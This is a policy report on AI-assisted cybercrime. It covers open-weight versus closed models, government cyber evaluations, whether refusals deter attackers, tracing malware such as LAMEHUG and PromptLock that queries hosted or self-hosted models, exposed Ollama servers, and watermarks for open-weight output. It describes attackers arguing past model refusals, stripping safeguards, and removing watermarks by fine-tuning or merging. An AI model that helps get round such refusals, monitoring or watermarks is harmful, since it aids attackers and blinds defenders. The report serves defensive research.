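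BI.ZONE's figure is evidence against a mass departure from closed models, because people who had given up on those models would have little reason to discuss the restrictions on them. But people who are about to leave might complain the most. Forum users post about what they find difficult or exciting, and may stop mentioning a tool once it becomes routine.

Hughes and colleagues also had a language model pick out threads about AI-assisted programming, and compared these with random samples. The selected threads alone gave a "wholly misleading" picture of what forum users were doing with AI. A firm that searches for posts about uncensored models could be misled in the same way, since it will find plenty of people who like them.

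Some criminals use both closed and open-weight models. Cyberoo, an Italian security company, describes a forum thread whose users combined several models and gave each a different job. They mentioned Claude and Gemini alongside GLM-5 and altered versions of GLM-5 and Qwen. Kimsuky's operators also had both local software and ChatGPT. If this is common, many attackers are using open-weight models alongside closed ones rather than leaving the closed ones.

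How much AI matters also depends on the crime. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraudsters on the dark-web forum Dread, found that AI came up mostly in discussions of tools and techniques. Only eight of more than 1,000 recorded events about carrying out a fraud or extracting the money involved AI. If fraudsters do move to private models, defenders will therefore mainly lose their view of preparation, which is also what they would have lost if the banned Claude accounts had used private models.

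### How far open-weight models lag

Attackers give up some capability when they choose an open-weight model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to measure how much in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, looked for the closed models with similar results, and compared release dates.

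The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert. Each model had five attempts at every task.

The second was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. To take over the network, a model has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times and recorded how far it got.

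| Test | Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Difference in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| 32-step network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| 32-step network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. That range applies to the leading open-weight model, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated network. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tune them for the work. But the simulated network had no defenders, and real attackers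 may face them.

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, the Claude model that the OALABS hacker used, on the network test. If the test is a fair guide, by June 2026 anyone could download a model about as good at long attacks as one that had helped a low-skilled hacker break into 14 companies.

Later tests show further progress. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released that July. It reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

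Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. In 41 tests based on flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, it never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the institutes did.

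A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability if closed models improve a lot in that time. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warned that its July figure couldn't predict whether open-weight models would match them. Tests by an American developer suggest that Zhipu's newest model has since caught up with Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

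### Price and hardware

Open-weight models can be far cheaper to use. AISI calculated that, at the developers' own prices, one full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at 28 cents.

These prices are for models running on the developers' servers, so a criminal who chooses DeepSeek because it costs 28 cents a task is sending DeepSeek the prompts, as knaithe did. Attackers who choose on price alone use hosted open-weight models, where a company could still keep logs, rather than private ones. Price matters less to criminals who use stolen accounts, since somebody else pays.

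Running the best open-weight models privately requires a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. Just loading them would take 18 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while a good gaming computer has one with perhaps 24 or 32. A criminal could rent the processors, but the rental company would then have a customer record and perhaps a payment to trace.

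Many criminals who run a model at home must therefore use a much smaller one, and AISI's figure of four to seven months doesn't apply to those. Hughes and colleagues' own research illustrates the compromise. They ran gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, on local machines to keep control of their forum data, and some criminals prefer local models for the same reason. The model took four days to sort the 97,895 threads. About 80% of the threads it marked as relevant were relevant, but it put almost all of them in the wrong category. Better instructions or a newer model would probably have helped.

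Lack of skill is another obstacle. Sophos found forum users asking each other for help with basic setup. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), one expert argued that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open-weight models require technical knowledge and computing power. Tools for running models locally have made installation easy, so this explanation fits beginners better than experienced hackers, and large models better than small ones.

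### Do stricter refusals help?

Companies that run closed models can make them refuse more hacking requests, which should protect potential victims. But if a hacker responds by downloading an uncensored model, the company can no longer watch, ban or report that person, and defenders lose whatever its investigators would have learned.

The evidence on how well refusals work is mixed. Talos concluded that they "accomplished little". The model helping the owner of the hijacked televisions, for example, began to object only after it had written the basic attack software. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that companies should build their own defences rather than rely on AI developers' safeguards. ReliaQuest thinks refusals are worthwhile if they push criminals onto weaker models. Hughes and colleagues found "compelling evidence" that they make AI harder for beginners to use in crime.

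These conclusions may be about different people. Talos recovered logs mostly from hackers who had kept using closed models, so people who gave up after a few refusals would be missing or have left little to find. The forums contain many beginners, including some who gave up. Even Talos' cases suggest that refusals slow attackers down. The owner of the televisions had to argue with the model repeatedly to get problems fixed, and BOSSAI's operator ended up with less reliable models.

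A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Take the extra harm that one attacker can do with an unmonitored closed model as 1. Let *d* be the fraction of that harm that the provider prevents by catching the attacker or warning victims, and *c* the usefulness of an open-weight model compared with the closed one. Then:

- an attacker who stays does 1 − *d*
- an attacker who switches does *c*
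- an attacker who gives up on AI does 0

Switching increases harm only if *c* is greater than 1 − *d*. Suppose providers prevent 30% of the harm (*d* = 0.3) and open-weight models are 90% as useful (*c* = 0.9). Each attacker who switches then adds 0.2 units of harm (0.9 − 0.7), while each one who gives up removes 0.7. Stricter refusals would still reduce total harm unless at least 3.5 attackers switched for every one who gave up. If open-weight models were only 60% as useful, even the attackers who switched would do less harm than before.

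The numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores that refusals also slow down the attackers who stay, which strengthens the case for refusals. It also ignores that defenders use what they learn from one attacker to protect themselves from others, and they lose that information whenever an attacker switches, which weakens the case. AISI's results suggest that *c* is rising, at least for attackers who can run or rent the largest models, so the case for strict refusals is probably weaker than it was in 2025.

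Nobody knows how many attackers would switch models if safeguards were stricter. Many have stayed with closed models so far, but the OALABS logs suggest this is partly because the models rarely refused them, so it is poor evidence of what they would do if refused more often. Talos' Spanish speaker and BOSSAI's operator both changed models after repeated refusals, and Unit 42 suspects that knaithe chose DeepSeek for the same reason. People who gave up are harder to find because there is no attack to investigate.

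Strict refusals also hinder defenders, who often need to ask the same questions as attackers. OALABS' researchers hit several of Claude's policy blocks while building a tool to analyse the hacker's logs. The special accounts for vetted security teams are meant to solve this, but the forum trade that ReliaQuest found suggests criminals want them too.

When a company's model refuses a request, the company still has the record and can investigate the account, as OpenAI did with one it linked to knaithe. The first few refusals may be especially informative because they show what a user wanted before they learned to hide it or left. But the records are useful only if people at the company review them, and defenders elsewhere benefit only if the company shares what it finds.

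Developers of open-weight models can also remove some of the hacking ability before they release the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, as fears grew that AI could make hacking worse, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company took cyberattack material out of the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The older Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the 9.5-point drop reversed about a sixth of the 57.5 points that other training had added.

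Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the company's account of this work unusually frank but noted that outsiders couldn't check the figures until Moonshot published the weights, which it had promised to do by 4 November. Moonshot also has a commercial reason not to cut much deeper, because a model that is good at programming is likely to be good at hacking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of general programming tasks, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%.

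Removing the material is harder to undo than adding refusals, which people can often strip out of a downloaded model fairly easily. An attacker who wants the missing knowledge back has to train the model again with suitable data. Defenders still can't see what anyone does with a private copy, but attackers gain less by switching to one.

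## Tracing hosted, stolen and exposed model access

Attackers who use an open-weight model often run it on somebody else's computer, and its owner may have records of what they did. In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported malware that queried an open-weight Qwen model while stealing files. The malware, which CERT-UA named LAMEHUG and Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, reached the model through Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models and lets customers use them online.

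CERT-UA linked the attack to the Russian group APT28 with moderate confidence, according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), published by its parent agency, SSSCIP. Google Threat Intelligence Group and MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) later named APT28 without that qualification. APT28 is another name for Forest Blizzard, the Russian military intelligence unit whose accounts OpenAI closed in February 2024. The ban may have encouraged the group to try other models, but no published evidence shows why it chose Qwen.

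### What the LAMEHUG file gave away

Ukrainian officials received an email that seemed to come from a ministry. When opened, the attachment displayed a decoy document while a hidden part of the program sent the model two fixed requests, one for Windows commands to collect details about the computer and its network, and one for commands to copy documents from the user's folders. The program ran whatever commands came back and uploaded the results. Other versions posed as an image generator and did make images, using a second hosted model.

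Analysts could read the requests without any AI company's help because the program file contained them. In *Analyzing LAMEHUG*, Simonovich (2025) recovered them from several versions of the malware, including one that stored them in Base64, which anyone can decode. The requests show what the attackers wanted to steal, as a provider's log would have. But the file doesn't include anything the attackers asked an AI while planning the campaign or writing the malware.

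Analysts could also replay the requests. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* describes intercepting the model's replies, reconstructing the commands, and writing rules to detect them on a victim's computer. Models can answer the same request differently each time, so a replay shows what the malware probably ran, though the commands on a particular victim's machine may have differed slightly.

One of Splunk's rules flags command-line programs that look up Hugging Face's address, which would cause many false alarms at a company with AI developers. Traffic that looks like AI use may also not involve a model. Akamai found malware that disguises its control messages as model requests.

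The file also contained conventional clues, such as the address of the server that received stolen files, along with a username and password. Another version of the malware uploaded the stolen files to a hacked website. Investigators could have followed these clues even if the malware had used no AI.

The access tokens were a newer kind of lead. Hugging Face requires a token with each request, and Simonovich estimated that the attackers used about 270. Only Hugging Face can match a token to an account, and how useful that match is depends on how the attackers got the token. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the tokens were probably stolen. In that case the account holders are also victims, and the useful evidence is the record of when and from where someone else used their tokens. Fishbein (2026) suggests in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* that the attackers could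 have opened free accounts, whose registration records might lead to them more directly.

Fishbein also writes, citing Splunk's analysis, that nobody had observed a token in the malware. Simonovich's estimate is probably better evidence, because it comes from examining the samples and Splunk's article doesn't discuss tokens.

Hugging Face could have disabled LAMEHUG by cancelling the tokens it used, although it would have had to find nearly all of them. The malware ran on victims' computers, so its requests came from their internet addresses. Hugging Face might have been able to use those addresses to identify and warn victims, much as Anthropic used its own records to warn GTG-1002's targets.

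However, no single company necessarily had the whole record. The web address in the malware shows that Hugging Face passed the Qwen requests to another hosting company, Hyperbolic. Hugging Face could match the tokens to accounts, while Hyperbolic had to process the prompts and may not have known whose they were. Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance* says the company doesn't store the prompts or replies it passes on, and that it keeps debugging logs for up to 30 days, without user data or tokens. If the same policy applied in July 2025, Hugging Face might have been able to identify the accounts but not what they had asked. The published analyses of LAMEHUG don't cite records from either company.

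PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that uses Gemini to rewrite its own code, was easier to deal with because Google had issued the Gemini key it contained, ran the model and employed the investigators. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the program and used the findings to improve Gemini's safeguards.

### PromptLock and the self-hosted version

PromptLock, which the security firm ESET announced on 26 August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware, was a university prototype. Researchers at New York University had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, and ESET found it there without knowing its origin. Infosecurity Magazine added the correction to its story on 5 September.

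*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a ransomware prototype that contains written instructions but almost no ready-made attack code. The program prompts a model to write code for each stage, runs the code, and prompts the model again to check whether it worked. The researchers used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, partly because cloud providers would have cancelled their keys or suspended their accounts. They ran the models on one computer and the ransomware on another.

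| Lead | LAMEHUG | PromptLock |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | In the file | In the file |
| Model | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | gpt-oss-20b |
| Access key | About 270 Hugging Face tokens | No model company's key |
| Who could suspend access to the model | Hugging Face | No model company |
| Where the prompts went | Hugging Face, then Hyperbolic | A server at a fixed address |
| Where stolen files went | A server or a hacked website | Two fixed web addresses |

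Self-hosting meant there was no account and no company that could close one, but most of the other leads remained. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* reports that its analysts redirected PromptLock to their own Ollama server and saw the prompts it sent. Their computer was too slow, so they extracted the prompts and submitted them by hand.

A real criminal's server address could lead investigators to a hosting company with a customer record, or to the owner of a hacked computer. If police seized the server, they might also recover the prompts. The university's setup stored every request and reply for later analysis, but a criminal might not store any of them.

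Splunk found the address of a separate server in the PromptLock file, and ESET also described a connection to a remote one. Some accounts miss this lead because they call the model "local". Fishbein, for example, writes that it ran on the infected computer and made no outside connections. Ollama is local to the machine it runs on, which doesn't have to be the victim's. Splunk also pointed out that gpt-oss-20b takes up about 13 gigabytes, which makes it impractical to download during an attack. If malware did run a model on the victim's machine, there would be no server to trace, but investigators could look for the files that local runners leave behind.

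Self-hosting also didn't remove refusals. In 30 test runs on simulated victims, the smaller gpt-oss model extracted information from sensitive files 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of computer. The larger one succeeded only 10% to 40% of the time, mainly because it often refused.

QUIETVAULT, malware that Google has seen in real attacks, steals passwords and similar secrets. It searches for more using any AI command-line tool the victim has already installed, so it needs no API key or model of its own. If the tool uses a model hosted by a company, that company receives the prompts under the victim's account. The victim may also have a copy of the prompts in the tool's history, and might recognise that nobody at the organisation wrote them.

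### Searching malware collections

Analysts can look for these clues before anyone reports an attack. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes two ways that SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne, searched files uploaded to VirusTotal. The team looked for text in the formats that AI companies use for their keys, and for text that resembled a prompt. A small language model then judged whether each prompt seemed malicious.

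The key search covered a year of uploads and found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had accidentally left a key inside (Paganini, 2025, *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*). The two methods led the team to MalTerminal, which asks GPT-4 to write ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. MalTerminal uses a version of OpenAI's API that the company has since retired, so it may be the earliest known malware of this kind. The team found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

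Fishbein's team ran a similar key search and found 647 keys, of which only three still worked. About 62% were for Gemini, mostly from Android apps. Fishbein suspects that AI companies search VirusTotal themselves and cancel any keys they find. Many of the files were also old, so developers may have already replaced the keys.

A key search would probably miss PromptLock, since someone who runs a private server doesn't need a company's key. A prompt search could still find it. If attackers move to self-hosted models, analysts will depend more on prompt searches, which can show what the malware was built to do but don't identify an account.

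Neither search shows how often such malware reaches real victims. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malicious files with some connection to AI and found only 12 (3%) on customers' computers. Those customer records end in June 2025, the month before CERT-UA reported LAMEHUG. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running. It included them because AI had probably helped to write the code or because the attackers had used AI as a lure.

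Malware that does call a model may gain nothing from it. Unit 42 found that another sample asked a model to name a way to avoid detection, logged the answer, and never acted on it.

### Model servers left open to the internet

Some people who run models on their own computers with Ollama accidentally let strangers use them. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but owners can open it to other machines, and by default it requires no password. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Nearly half could use outside tools, for example to run code. According to The Hacker News (2026), a little over 30% were in China.

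Other counts are much lower. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, an earlier study, found 10,600 exposed servers, and LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 in February 2026. The newsletter article *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that a search on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found over 25,000 in April 2026, up from 1,139 when Cisco Talos ran the same search in September 2025. Shodan has become better at recognising Ollama, which may explain part of the 22-fold increase, but the article says this probably doesn't explain all of it.

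The totals differ partly because SentinelLABS and Censys counted every host they saw in almost ten months, while a single search counts hosts visible at roughly one time. If each of the 7.23 million observations by SentinelLABS and Censys is one host seen on one day, they saw an average of about 24,700 hosts a day, which is close to the number that Shodan showed in April. About 23,000 hosts also produced most of the activity. So 25,000 is probably a better estimate than 175,000 of how many exposed servers an attacker could find on a given day.

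Even that number may overstate how many are usable. In the earlier Censys study, only 1,500 of the 10,600 servers (14%) answered either of two test prompts. Exposure also makes misuse possible, but it doesn't mean that anyone has misused the server.

Better evidence shows that people are looking for such servers. The security firm GreyNoise set up decoys that imitated AI servers and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026). Most of the activity seemed to be reconnaissance. The blog HackingPassion reports that a single campaign sent 80,000 requests in 11 days, so we can't tell from the total how many attackers there were.

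Criminals also resell access. Fishbein describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which sells subscriptions to a service that passes customers' requests to other people's Ollama servers. The owner of each server could record the requests it receives, but many owners don't know anyone else is using their server. The resellers could record all their customers' prompts, so if police seized such a service, they might recover something close to a provider's log for many attackers.

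Defenders could also collect prompts by running decoys with working models. Attackers who used a decoy as a free model would send their prompts to the defenders. This might partly replace provider logs, but the defenders would pay for a model that helps criminals unless they limited what it could answer. Published results from GreyNoise's decoys mainly show people looking for models, not using them for attacks.

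### Stolen keys and accounts

Some exposed servers give access to closed models as well as open-weight ones. Fishbein's team found that about 24% of the exposed servers running LocalAI, a program similar to Ollama, also passed requests to closed models and held working keys for them. A stranger using one of these servers might be sending prompts to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google under the owner's account. As with other stolen access, the AI company would at first trace the prompts in its log to the owner instead of the stranger.

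Attackers have many other credentials to steal. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 working credentials in public datasets, including administrator keys for cloud services. An administrator key could let a thief rent computing power and run a model at the victim's expense. The cloud company would know which account paid and perhaps where the thief connected from, but it normally wouldn't read the prompts. That total includes credentials for databases and other services, and doesn't show that attackers used any of them to run AI.

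Fishbein groups the ways attackers get access to models into five routes. The table sorts these routes by who might have evidence, and adds rented machines.

| How the attacker gets access | Who could see the prompts | Who might help identify the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal chatbot | The seller, and sometimes the company behind the model | The seller or a payment service |
| An intermediary that pays for the account | The model's provider | The intermediary, if it knows its customer |
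| A free or keyless service | The service, and any company it passes requests to | The service, though it may have only an email or internet address |
| A stolen key | The company that accepts the key | That company, starting from the victim's account |
| An exposed server | The owner, and any reseller | The owner or reseller, if they keep connection records |
| A rented machine running a private model | Usually only the attacker | The cloud company, from its customer and payment records |

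### Misuse reports from model hosts

Companies that host open-weight models could close much of the gap that LAMEHUG exposed. They could check for known malicious prompts, shut down accounts, warn infected customers' organisations, and publish what they find, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do.

Many hosts keep too little data for that. According to FriendliAI's *Zero data retention*, the company doesn't save prompts or replies by default. DeepInfra generally records only details such as the cost of a request, but it may examine a small portion of requests for security. These two companies and Hugging Face are not a representative sample, but they show that a company can handle a prompt without keeping a copy.

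The strongest objection is privacy. A rule that made every host keep every prompt would drive away customers who choose these services partly because nobody keeps their medical notes, contracts or source code. It would also create a valuable target for thieves. Security teams need to keep their data private too. After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with an open-weight model on its own machines so that the attacker's data and the exposed credentials stayed inside the company. The discussion below Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) quotes this as an advantage of running the model privately.

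Hosts could help defenders without storing every prompt. LAMEHUG sent the same requests from every infected computer, so if CERT-UA shared the text of those requests, a host could check incoming prompts against it and save only the matches. The host could also cancel reported access tokens without reading anyone's prompts. Similarly, American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know about but doesn't require them to search for it.

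A limited duty like this would be much better at catching malware that uses fixed prompts than at catching a person who types new ones. It would also reward hosts that avoid learning about misuse. Requiring hosts to act on credible tips and publish the number of accounts they close would reduce that incentive. Hosts in other countries could ignore the rule, and DeepSeek's silence about misuse of its own API suggests some would. But the rule would have covered LAMEHUG if it had applied to Hugging Face.

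### Customer checks at cloud companies

Cloud companies could verify customers' identities before renting them the processors that run large models. This could help defenders link a server address, like the one in PromptLock, to a name, though it wouldn't show them any prompts.

In January 2021, Executive Order 13984 told the US Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The department's January 2024 proposal would also have made the companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with hacking, but President Trump revoked the separate order behind that requirement in January 2025. The identity checks were still only a proposal in mid-2025, though the department may have acted since. The reporting requirement would have done little about attackers who use existing models, because it covered only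 training.

Attackers who own their hardware would avoid these identity checks. Splunk says 16 gigabytes of graphics memory is enough to run gpt-oss-20b, the model PromptLock uses, and an ordinary gaming computer can have that much. Other attackers could rent hardware from a company abroad or use a stolen account. The checks would also take up honest customers' time, and small cloud companies might struggle to pay for them.

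The checks would matter most for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, because few criminals can run them on their own hardware. Checks could apply only above a certain amount of computing power, which would spare most small customers. But as small models become better at hacking, a fixed threshold would cover fewer of the attackers who matter.

### An exchange for signals about AI agents

LAMEHUG also shows why defenders might want a place to combine evidence. Ukraine had the malware, Hugging Face could identify the accounts, and Hyperbolic processed the prompts. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes that governments set up an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, which collects signals about online scams. Model providers, cloud platforms and other companies that run infrastructure for AI agents would contribute. The existing agreement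 among Frontier Model Forum members covers large AI developers, so it would leave out many of the hosts in cases like this one.

An exchange could send companies a malicious prompt, a stolen token or a server address within minutes, and each company could check its own records, so the exchange would not need to collect whole conversations. Anyone who receives a working token could misuse it, so the exchange could send each token only to the company that issued it and give the others a fingerprint that lets them recognise the token but not use it.

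The main weakness of an exchange is that companies may not contribute, though governments could require participation from those that sell them AI services. Hosts that keep no prompts may have little to share, but even they could provide account and network details. An exchange would get no data directly from a model on an attacker's own computer. Security firms could contribute prompts found in malware, which would help with self-hosted models too.

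A fast exchange could also spread mistakes. ESET mistook PromptLock, which university researchers had built, for criminal malware, and the public correction took about ten days. If companies had automatically blocked everything connected with it, they might have suspended the researchers' accounts. Each report would need to state how strong the evidence was and whether anyone had seen the malware in a real attack, and companies would need a quick way to withdraw a report that turned out to be wrong.

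## Watermarks in the output of open-weight models

Investigators can follow a server address or an access key only if an attacker leaves one behind. A watermark would let them tell from a text alone, such as a phishing email or a fake news article, that a particular model probably generated it. Google and Anthropic now watermark text from their closed models. Open-weight models are harder to watermark because anyone who downloads one can change how it runs.

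### How a green-list watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score, and a program called the sampler uses the scores to pick one. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a way to hide a pattern in these picks in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), and many later schemes build on it.

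Before choosing each token, the sampler uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to colour a fixed fraction, *g*, of the vocabulary green and the rest red. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. If "big" and "large" would both fit and only "large" is green, the model becomes more likely to write "large". The colours change at every step, so a reader sees nothing odd. Anyone with the key can recreate the colours and count the green tokens without the model, as *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) explains.

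In ordinary text, about a fraction *g* of the tokens will be green by chance. The detector calculates how far the real count is above that:

*z* = (*G* − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*))

*G* is the number of green tokens and *T* is the total number of tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the green count normally varies by chance.

Suppose an email has 200 tokens and *g* is 0.5. Without a watermark, about 100 tokens should be green, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If 130 are green, *z* is 30 / 7.07, or 4.24. About one in 90,000 unmarked emails would score that high, so a company that checked ten million of them would get roughly 110 false alarms.

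If someone rewrites the email and the green count falls to 110, *z* drops to 1.41. About one unmarked email in 13 scores that high, so the score no longer reliably indicates a watermark. A longer text's score could, because *z* grows with the square root of the length, but with 55% of its tokens green it would need 1,800 tokens to reach the original 4.24.

Pushing the model harder towards green tokens makes the watermark easier to detect but can make the writing worse. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments, the average *z* passed 5 after 35 tokens. The sampler in that test compared several continuations before choosing one, which raised the share of green tokens.

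Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that avoids favouring any fixed set of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares it to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as varied, but someone who knows where in pi the players started can check whether they used those digits. Google tested the method on some Gemini users and found no significant difference between their ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

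### Why a downloaded model can leave it out

The sampler is separate from the model's weights. A company that offers a closed model runs the sampler on its own servers, so customers can't replace it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model also runs the sampler and can use one that adds no watermark. Google has released SynthID-Text for use with Hugging Face's software, according to InfoQ (2026), but an attacker has no reason to turn it on.

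Companies that host open-weight models control the sampler, just as the developer of a closed model does, so they could watermark everything their customers generate even if the model's developer had added no watermark. Only self-hosted models need a watermark that works with any sampler, which the developer has to build into the weights.

### Building the watermark into the weights

One way to do this is distillation, in which the developer trains a copy of the model to imitate the output of a watermarked version until the copy produces the pattern by itself. Other methods change the weights directly. GaussMark adds random noise to some of them, and a scheme called Unremovable permanently raises the scores of certain tokens.

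*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes only the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into a score for each token. The altered layer favours one of several green lists depending on the meaning of the text so far. A paraphrase has much the same meaning, so it tends to get the same lists and keep more of the pattern. To detect the watermark, the developer compares how likely the text is under the released model and under a private, unmarked version.

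Bakshi and colleagues tested four schemes on Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023. For most tests, they generated 500 news passages of 200 tokens each. They set each detector to flag 1% of human-written passages by mistake, then measured how many of the model's passages it caught.

| Scheme | Unchanged model | Compressed model | Paraphrased text | News text after further training | Replies to instructions after further training |
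|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 99.8% | 100% | 91% | 100% | 70% |
| Unremovable | 99.4% | 99.4% | 72% | 97% | 71% |
| Distilled green list | 98.6% | 97.6% | 60% | 95% | 9% |
| GaussMark | 85% | 85% | 55% | 78% | 30% |

Compression, which stores the weights less precisely so that a model fits on cheaper hardware, did almost no damage to the watermark. That matters because people who run models at home often compress them. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, did much more damage. The last two columns show results for models that Bakshi and colleagues had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The watermark lasted well in news text but weakened in the kind of text used in that fine-tuning. The 9% figure is uncertain because the distilled scheme's results varied widely across three runs.

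In another test, Bakshi and colleagues trained the models on up to 60 million tokens of web text. All four watermarks weakened, though OpenStamp's held up best. They then replaced OpenStamp's altered layer and retrained it on 800 million tokens, but the model still wrote far worse than before. An attacker would therefore find it hard to remove that layer without making the model's writing much worse.

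In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026), Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues found a larger drop in detection after fine-tuning. They put a distilled green-list watermark into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned copies on mathematics or German. Detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% in the subject of the fine-tuning and to 28–40% in other subjects. Bakshi and colleagues used different models, training data and watermarking schemes, so it's hard to say why watermarks in news text survived so much better in their tests.

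Scharff and colleagues focused mainly on merging, which combines the weights of two or more models without new training. Hobbyists do this often, and Hugging Face has more than 40,000 merged models. When the team merged a model carrying the GaussMark watermark in equal parts with its unmarked original, detection fell from about 89% to 34%. Most people who merge models aren't trying to remove a watermark, but they could do so by accident.

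To help the watermark survive merging, the team simulated merging during training. At every step, they blended the model with its unmarked original in random proportions and trained it so that the blend would still produce the watermark. For one common merging method, this improved detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. The training took about six hours on eight graphics processors, which a large developer could easily afford. But the largest model they tested has eight billion parameters, far fewer than the models attackers most want.

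Neither team's main experiments included models altered to stop refusing requests, such as the ones BOSSAI's operator used. The fine-tuning results suggest that such alterations could weaken a watermark, but how much would depend on the method used.

A new watermark also doesn't mark the output of models that people have already downloaded. OpenStamp doesn't work if the unmarked weights are public, because anyone could use those instead or compare the two versions to find the difference. Bakshi and colleagues released marked versions of four popular models, but the unmarked originals remain available, so the marked versions are only demonstrations. Watermarks in new models would become useful gradually, as attackers replaced their older models.

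### One message or many

A false-alarm rate of 1% is fine for comparing schemes but far too high for an email filter. Among ten million messages, it would produce about 100,000 false alarms. Bakshi and colleagues also tested OpenStamp at a rate of 0.1% and still caught over 99% of unaltered passages on several kinds of text, but that rate would still produce about 10,000 false alarms. Their detector's error rate also isn't known for every kind of writing. Its typical score on unmarked text depends on the source, so a threshold set on news stories might be wrong for invoices.

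Even a weak watermark could help someone investigating many texts from one source. If people wrote all 300 articles on a suspicious website, a detector with a 1% false positive rate should flag about three. If a fine-tuned model wrote them all and the detector catches only 20%, it will flag about 60. An analyst could be fairly confident in that result after checking that similar, genuine websites don't also score high. Influence operations, which publish a lot, are therefore better candidates than a single phishing email.

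### What theory says about the limits

Miranda Christ and colleagues presented their Unremovable watermark in 2024 as provably robust, but such a proof applies only to attackers who fit its assumptions. Bakshi and colleagues object that Unremovable favours the same tokens whatever the context, so an attacker could work out which ones and avoid them. The lower detection rates in the table come from short passages and from changes the proof may not cover, so they don't refute it. They do show that defenders shouldn't expect the watermark to be as hard to remove as its name suggests.

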